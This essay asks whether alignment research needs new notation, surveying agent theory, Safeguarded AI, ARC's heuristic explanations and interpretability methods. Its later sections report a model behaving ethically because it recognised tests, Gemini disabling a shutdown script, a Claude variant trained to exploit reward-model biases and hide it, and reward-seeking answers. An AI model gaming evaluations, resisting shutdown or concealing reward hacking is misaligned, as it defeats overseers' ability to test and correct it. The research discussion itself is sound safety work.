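The best-known statement of the complaint is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is set in a world with aeroplanes and rockets but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Beth, a researcher, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso, her critic, suggests pointing the nose at the Moon and steering along the way. Beth's institute works on questions that seem irrelevant to him, including how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever, and how to get from changing accelerations to positions by adding up many tiny arrows. These questions stand for problems MIRI was studying, such as how an agent can trust a successor of similar design, and how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved.

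Beth wants claims precise enough that one person can say what a design does in a given scenario and another can show that it does something else. She does not expect mathematics to guarantee that a rocket will arrive. This is a good argument for giving terms fixed meanings, but a field can lack fixed meanings because it lacks the right concepts.

The cannonball problem suggests that Beth mostly lacks concepts, because one can solve it without the notation of calculus. A falling object drops about 4.9 metres in its first second. The Earth's radius r is about 6,370,000 metres, and over a distance d the surface curves away from a straight line by about d²/2r. The ball stays at the same height if the two are equal:

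d²/2r = 4.9, so d ≈ 7,900

The ball therefore has to travel at about 7.9 kilometres a second. The calculation needs only school geometry, but Beth would first need to know that the ball keeps its sideways speed while it falls, and that it always falls towards the centre of the Earth. Newton had both ideas and wrote the *Principia* without his dot notation. Calculus becomes much more useful for a real rocket, whose thrust and weight keep changing.

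The comparison has other limits. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier MIRI essay, acknowledges that we know only in hindsight that calculus was the thing to invent. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that reaching the Moon took more than theory, and that many of the other problems were at least as hard. Everyone in the dialogue also knows what the Moon is and could tell whether a rocket had landed there, whereas alignment theorists have no equally clear description of success.

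### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe what they think is missing by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can look for the presses that give the best result. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, she can alter herself, and parts of her may work against the rest.

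Theorists understand agents like Alexei well. AIXI, a model devised by Marcus Hutter, defines an ideal one in a single formula. It considers every computable environment and gives each program that simulates one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI, and AIXI is not part of any environment it considers.

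Emmy's trouble shows up in a very simple choice. A program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it knows its own source code. It follows these rules:

1. Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars".
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

The program always takes the 5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems bound to take the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because standard logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The program's own logic can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, a logical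 system that can prove this can also prove P, so the program finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Every symbol in this argument has an exact meaning, and every step is valid. The program lacks a sensible account of what would happen if it did something it is not going to do. Logicians could invent a new symbol for that kind of "if", but they would still have to work out its rules. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that some of the failures people attribute to AIXI really occur. They worked within the existing mathematics of AIXI, using a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

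### Influence diagrams

Causal influence diagrams avoid the puzzle about an agent's own choices by marking one variable in advance as the decision. They add decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal model. The agent chooses the rule for a decision node to maximize the value of a utility node. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the diagrams to work out which variables an agent has a reason to influence.

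One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks:

```
posts ──> user's opinions ──> clicks
  └─────────────────────────────^
```

Under their rule, a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. The user's opinions lie on such a path. Suppose that angry posts make users angry, and that calm users click on 30% of posts while angry users click on 50%. The system then raises its click rate by 20 percentage points when it makes calm users angry.

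The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. There is then no arrow from the changed opinions to the reward, which removes the incentive to change them. If the model predicts a 30% chance of a click for every post, making someone angry neither raises nor lowers the reward, so the system may still do it by accident.

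Half of the rule is easy to prove. If the decision can't affect a variable, or the variable can't affect the utility, the agent gains nothing by controlling that variable. The other half establishes only that the incentive exists for some set of numbers, so the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues add that people need to know the causal relationships beforehand, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change.

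Influence diagrams have exact meanings and valid rules, and they have also led to new results. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that works backwards from an agent's behaviour to its beliefs. Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible. Treatment A works only for one illness and treatment B only for another, and the doctor believes that B cures 60% of the patients who have the second illness. We tell the doctor what share of patients have the first illness, and gradually raise it. If the doctor switches from B to A when the share reaches 0.4, the two treatments must look equally good at that point:

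0.4 × p = 0.6 × 0.6

The doctor therefore acts as if A cures p = 90% of the patients it suits. Richens and Everitt prove that repeated tests of this kind almost always recover a causal model of everything that affects the utility, provided the agent does nearly as well as possible in every test. The theorem does not show whether the agent stores that model internally.

The method works only if the utility is known. When the goal and the beliefs are both unknown, many combinations fit the same behaviour, as with the drone. For a trained network, the utility node is the hardest part of the diagram to fill in. Researchers can't safely fill it in with the training reward because, as Levine notes, a network often ends up pursuing something else.

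### Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames leave out goals and beliefs and describe only an agent's choices. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of acts, a set of possible environments, and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination. Their example is a driver choosing a road, where the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
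|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she discovers a fast country road with a pleasant view, the table gains a third row, with a 6 in every column. A morphism connects the old table to the new one. It translates acts forwards with a function g and environments backwards with a function h, and it has to preserve outcomes:

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

Here a is an act in the old table, f is an environment in the new one, and the dot and the star give the outcomes in the old and new tables, respectively. Translating every road and every kind of weather to itself meets the condition. For example, the seaside road in rain gives 1 in both tables.

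Garrabrant and colleagues use this framework to define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company. The definition also covers commitments. A driver who has promised to avoid the seaside has fewer options than before, so the theory treats her as a subagent of her earlier self. The notation helps here because it is hard to see in ordinary language that these two cases have the same structure.

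But the theory can't identify agents. Swapping the rows and columns of the driver's table gives another valid frame, in which the weather makes the choice and the driver is its environment. Whoever writes the table has to decide beforehand where the agent ends and the world begins. The theory also assumes that the agent can freely choose any row, which Emmy's situation puts in doubt.

The mathematics was not new either, since Cartesian frames are the same as Chu spaces, which category theorists already studied. Garrabrant and colleagues recommend the frames to philosophers as a tool for decision theory, and use drivers and companies as examples rather than trained networks.

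### When must two observers share a concept?

A person and a machine may not agree on what the rows, columns and outcomes of such a table should be. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's concepts must translate into another's. Their observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

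- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** One can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. An observer can determine it by measuring either of two distant portions of the gas. Once the observer knows the temperature, measuring the molecules in one portion provides almost no further information about those in the other.

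Wentworth and Lorell assume that both observers' latents meet the mediation condition. They prove that Alice is then guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. A natural latent is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Bob's latent must contain all such information. For the converse, suppose Alice can compute her latent from any latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing it again. Alice must therefore be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone. By the same argument, she must be able to compute it from X₂ alone, so her latent is natural.

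The theorem also allows for small errors. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually gives the same answer, unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer on average. Someone who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias can therefore work out her answer with at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

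Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to supplying a missing concept. People have long wondered whether a machine's concepts could be untranslatable, and the theorem gives an exact condition under which they can be translated. Wentworth and Lorell write their proofs in an old notation, Bayesian networks, which are a standard kind of diagram in probability theory.

Levine calls natural latents a first answer, which seems right. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it, and some pairs of variables have no natural latent. Alice and Bob must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. They won't agree on predictions if one of them is a machine that predicts something much better than people do, which is the case where people would most want a translation. Wentworth and Lorell offer theorems and examples but no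 experiments on trained networks.

The historical argument's third premise therefore looks weak for alignment theory. Theorists could state all these problems, including the one about the two bills, in existing notations, but they lack a way to identify a system's goals when nobody has labelled its parts. Two larger projects look for guarantees about AI systems without first settling what a goal is.

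### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, according to its programme page. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. Powerful AI systems would act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check mathematically that their actions were safe. This requires a formal model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and an easily checked proof, called a certificate.

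A heating system is a simple example. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target. Suppose that the heating halves x every minute, and that draughts then change it by some amount w between −1 and 1:

next x = x/2 + w

The specification is that x must stay between −2 and 2. If x is at most 2, then the next x is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, and the same holds on the negative side. This calculation is the certificate that a room that starts within the limits stays within them. But the guarantee depends on the model. If a draught can change the temperature by 1.5 degrees, the next x can reach 2.5.

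Engineers describe systems in many separate languages, such as differential equations for physical motion and Markov processes for chance events. ARIA wants one language that can contain them all, with exact meanings and rules for combining models. ARIA's *Funded projects* calls the intended result "a dissertation-length definition". The programme expects to build it on category theory and its diagrams.

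The plan has changed a good deal since 2024. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning branch and moved its £18 million to mathematical tools. The programme now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software and control systems, starting with cybersecurity.

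In late 2026 the language is still under development, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which described data as tables and became the basis of the database language SQL. The new language's main users would be AI agents. Ammann cites an earlier American programme as evidence that verification can work on real systems. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann adds that writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size, a problem that AI tools are meant to address.

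This is the best case in alignment research for a missing notation, because engineers already have working models but can't easily combine them. But the language would not explain what a neural network has learned. Ammann writes that the language can already accommodate a network as a continuous function, much as a string diagram can put any function in a box. People would also still have to decide which outcomes are harmful before writing a specification.

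### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants guarantees based on a network's internals. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. Complete proofs about large networks are usually infeasible. A heuristic explanation instead gives a best estimate, which can change when someone points out something new.

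Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal sums, A and B, both exceed 30. Each adds up 100 independent random inputs that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each sum then has a standard deviation of 10, and exceeds 30 with a probability of about 0.00135. If nobody has noticed a connection between A and B, the estimate treats them as independent:

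0.00135 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.0000018

This is about one case in 550,000. If that were right, running the network on 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly show no danger, so a sample of that size would not be enough to distinguish the probability from zero. Noticing that A and B add up the same 100 inputs would raise the estimate to 0.00135, or about one in 740, whereas no such discovery could overturn a valid proof.

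ARC's earlier plan, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, was to define such explanations formally, find specific enough ones for important behaviours, and check whether a given instance of a behaviour happens for the reason in the explanation. ARC thought the plan was most likely to fail at finding the explanations. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses this name for the conjecture that a method that works from a network's structure can estimate the network's behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. The method may need advice about the structure, and the explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network.

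*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes the principle as a welcome, clear goal for mechanistic interpretability, whose goals have often been vague. This goal is very different from giving people a better notation, because if ARC succeeds, a computer could draw reliable conclusions from a network's internals without its users understanding them any better.

The results on trained networks are modest so far. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* covers experiments in estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that used the models' internals did better than random sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights. ARC has since found methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, and has launched a public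 contest to improve its estimates for random multi-layer perceptrons. Those networks are untrained, so success with them would not show that the methods can handle the structure that training produces.

ARC hopes to eventually estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan also requires a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, so ARC too would need an exact description of what people want. One critic, in the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that would improve and test the assumptions behind existing interpretability work, without trying to found a universal theory. The person who replied called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began.

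## Can the work go on without a new notation?

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour before its release, the rate came out at 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic partly got round this with arithmetic from a first course in linear algebra. They took two prompts, one of which suggested a test while the other did not, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

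v = h(test) − h(no test)

They then ran Sonnet on the tests again and subtracted a multiple of v from its activations as it worked:

h′ = h − αv

Sonnet now misbehaved about 8% of the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this as its main example. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the single vector, despite all the effort researchers had put into them.

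The 8% figure is rough because the subtraction removed only part of Sonnet's awareness of being tested, and because changing a model's activations can itself cause odd behaviour. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

Some problems need even less. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of maths problems and warned it that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it had finished the list. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

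Plain text search can also find a planted goal. For an auditing exercise, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the programs that score models' answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide this. An AI auditor that could search the documents typically entered "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. Auditors that could also search the later training data did worse because they mostly searched that data instead.

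In the Gemini case, people learned why the model resisted shutdown and confirmed the explanation by changing the prompt. For that one question, the case refutes the strongest version of the claim, that understanding requires new notation. The Sonnet case is weaker evidence, because researchers changed the model's behaviour while understanding very little of what was happening inside it. But it shows that some safety work can succeed without the understanding that a notation is supposed to provide.

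### Should researchers give up on full understanding?

The DeepMind team used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, and now considers that goal far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models now also reason in long chains and use outside tools, and most existing techniques work poorly on both. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision was probably dead.

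Instead, the team recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and a proxy task, meaning a measurable problem in a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. It advises them to try prompts, steering vectors and simple classifiers before more elaborate methods. The team still welcomes exploration driven only by curiosity, but says researchers should set a time limit (it aims for two weeks) and then show that their findings help with some task.

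The team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. During 2024 it judged autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from sparse features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody was looking for.

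*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher who works on sparse circuits, defends the older aim of full understanding. It compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again, which gives no idea when the software will next fail. Someone who understands the fault can often tell. The essay also argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, and that there is plenty of room to improve because every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures they have thought of.

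One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model. Looking up only the part relevant to a question doesn't solve this, because a perfect answer would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. Another commenter defended the ambitious aim, arguing that simple detectors work only for a limited time. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding deception, the training may teach the model to hide its deception.

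A more general objection, raised in the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to pursue it, but argues that too many already do.

Feynman's diagrams, the best historical example of a new notation, would probably have passed this programme's test, even though a new notation looks like the kind of slow investment the programme discourages. Feynman was solving hard problems unusually fast before anyone had agreed on the rules for his diagrams. Inventors of a notation for neural networks could aim for something similar on a proxy task. Until one of them succeeds, the failure of sparse autoencoders to beat one subtraction is a reason to doubt the bolder claim that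 better ways of describing networks would greatly speed progress.

### Laws before symbols

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, and expect the big advance to come from it. Everything that goes into training is explicit: the architecture, the data, the objective, and the rule that adjusts the weights. Researchers can also record every weight at every step. On this view the obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity", which physicists already know how to deal with. They solve simplified cases exactly, study what happens as a system becomes infinitely large, and look for simple laws about averages.

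Their account of networks without nonlinear steps gives a good idea of what such a theory looks like. The smallest example multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. Suppose the right answer is s times the input, and training reduces the error ½(s − ab)² in tiny steps. In Newton's notation, the weights then change at the rates

ȧ = b(s − ab), ḃ = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

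u̇ = ȧb + aḃ = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that grow towards a limit. The product u stays small for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. If it starts at u₀, it gets halfway after a time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

A larger linear network can learn many patterns at once. Under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights, each pattern follows its own equation of this kind, with s as its strength. Starting from u₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at t = 0.75 and one of strength 1 at t = 2.3, so the network learns the stronger pattern about three times as fast. Simon and colleagues point out that ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler things first.

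Another result bears on whether trained networks have short descriptions. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three, changing only a number that multiplies the larger network's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights of the 200 neurons grow and turn until they cluster around the directions of the three neurons they are imitating. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly move, although the error still falls. A description in terms of three features would suit the first network but not the second, and better notation could not remove that difference.

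Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. With a theory of training, interpretability researchers could work out which quantities matter in a large model, and when to expect features at all. But the theory would mostly predict averages over many neurons. Its proponents consider tracking individual weights in practical systems all but hopeless, and they expect the theory to fail for many small or hand-built networks. Researchers would still have to look inside a model to learn how it adds two numbers.

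These results use calculus, linear algebra and probability in their usual notation. They refute the strongest version of the claim for some questions about training, such as why a linear network learns one pattern before another. If the rest of the theory works out, it will also weaken the bolder version by showing that the field lacked laws rather than notation. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers so far have only separate solutions for different nonlinear toy models and no framework that unites them. Neither outcome would refute the modest version, that new notation would help, since Feynman's diagrams helped physicists who already had the laws.

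### Asking a model instead

People may not need to read activations at all if a language model can do it for them. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Activation Oracles*, the researchers trained models to answer questions in English about another model's activations. They put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and add the activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h at that position:

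h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps only the direction of v, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the result the same length as h. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as yes-or-no questions about a text or requests for the words just before or after a passage.

A good test uses a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word isn't in the prompt, so the oracle can't read it there. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that, in exchange, the oracle doesn't show how it reached an answer, so people can't build an account of the mechanism from its answers. They also acknowledge that it often guesses wrongly.

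An activation oracle's stated confidence also doesn't show whether its answer is right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on secret words and found them right on 17% to 65% of samples. One oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times worked better, since the correct answer came back in 75% of the tries and the wrong one in 10%.

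More training does not always help either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from secret-keeping models can become unable to detect the concept they are meant to find. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also gives some evidence that models that describe activations draw on their own general knowledge rather than on the activations.

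### Checking a description by working backwards

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, devised a way to train such a model without knowing the right answers. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of English. A second copy sees only the paragraphs and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction ĥ is close to the original. The usual score is

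1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (variance of h)

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The versions for three Claude models score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who wrote in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

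In the auditing exercise with the invented Oxford study, the method helped most when auditors had no access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who used the method found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors who used other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the planted biases, but not the idea that connected the biases.

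The descriptions are unreliable in detail. Given a text about a musician whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one autoencoder gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in the same passage. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports this example from a check of four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, since a model can expect words that the text doesn't contain. The descriptions do carry information, because a reader model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

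The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are somewhat better. Claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, claims about people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and use other methods, including attribution graphs, to confirm what they find.

A good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment in which one autoencoder started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, yet its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder that started normally. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters most for the reconstruction.

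The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, always with length 1. Without a description, a guess of "right" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 in the four cases, which average 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the guess then has a squared error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the score doesn't improve. To address this, they also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that ruling out "up" and "down" improves its guess. In their tests, this kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

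Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can pick out an activation correctly while wrongly describing what it does, much as a catalogue number picks out a painting without describing it. The numbers above support this, but the text isn't an arbitrary code like a catalogue number. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowers the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the meaning of the words.

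Editing a description is a stricter test than reconstruction. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but it could see from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then became much more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld object that the added vector may work like an extra instruction, so the result doesn't show that the original description had captured a belief. Their objection seems right, and the researchers who ran the experiment could not easily reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public service.

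English descriptions of this kind aren't a notation, because they have no fixed meaning in terms of activations and no rules for deriving one from another. They still led people to the fault behind the Russian replies, so they refute the strongest version of the claim for that question. If the descriptions were reliable, they would weaken the case for even the modest version, since people who could just ask would have less use for a notation. But most of their detailed claims are wrong, so although they are a good source of hypotheses, people still need something exact to test those hypotheses with.

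### Explanations that nobody reads

The autoencoder trained on falsehoods comes close to producing an explanation that only a machine can use. Its reconstructor recovers most of an activation from text that would mislead any person who read it, so people learn nothing about the model from that text.

People can trust a machine-checked proof without trusting whatever produced it, because a proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Proof checkers have since confirmed the theorem, but many mathematicians still feel they don't know why it is true.

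The same difference would matter for neural networks. The certificate for the heating system fits on one line, and a reader can see why the room stays within its limits and what would break the guarantee. A ten-million-line certificate could give a neural network an equally firm guarantee. But if engineers retrained the network, nobody could tell from the certificate which parts of the argument still held, and the engineers would need the machine to generate a new certificate.

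A proof that no person has read gives knowledge without much understanding. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to release a model, in which case safety would not require a notation that makes networks readable. People would still have to read the theorem, because a proof checker can confirm that the proof establishes the theorem but not that the theorem means what people wanted. To prove that a model never deceives its users, for example, someone has to define deception exactly, in terms that people can read and argue about.
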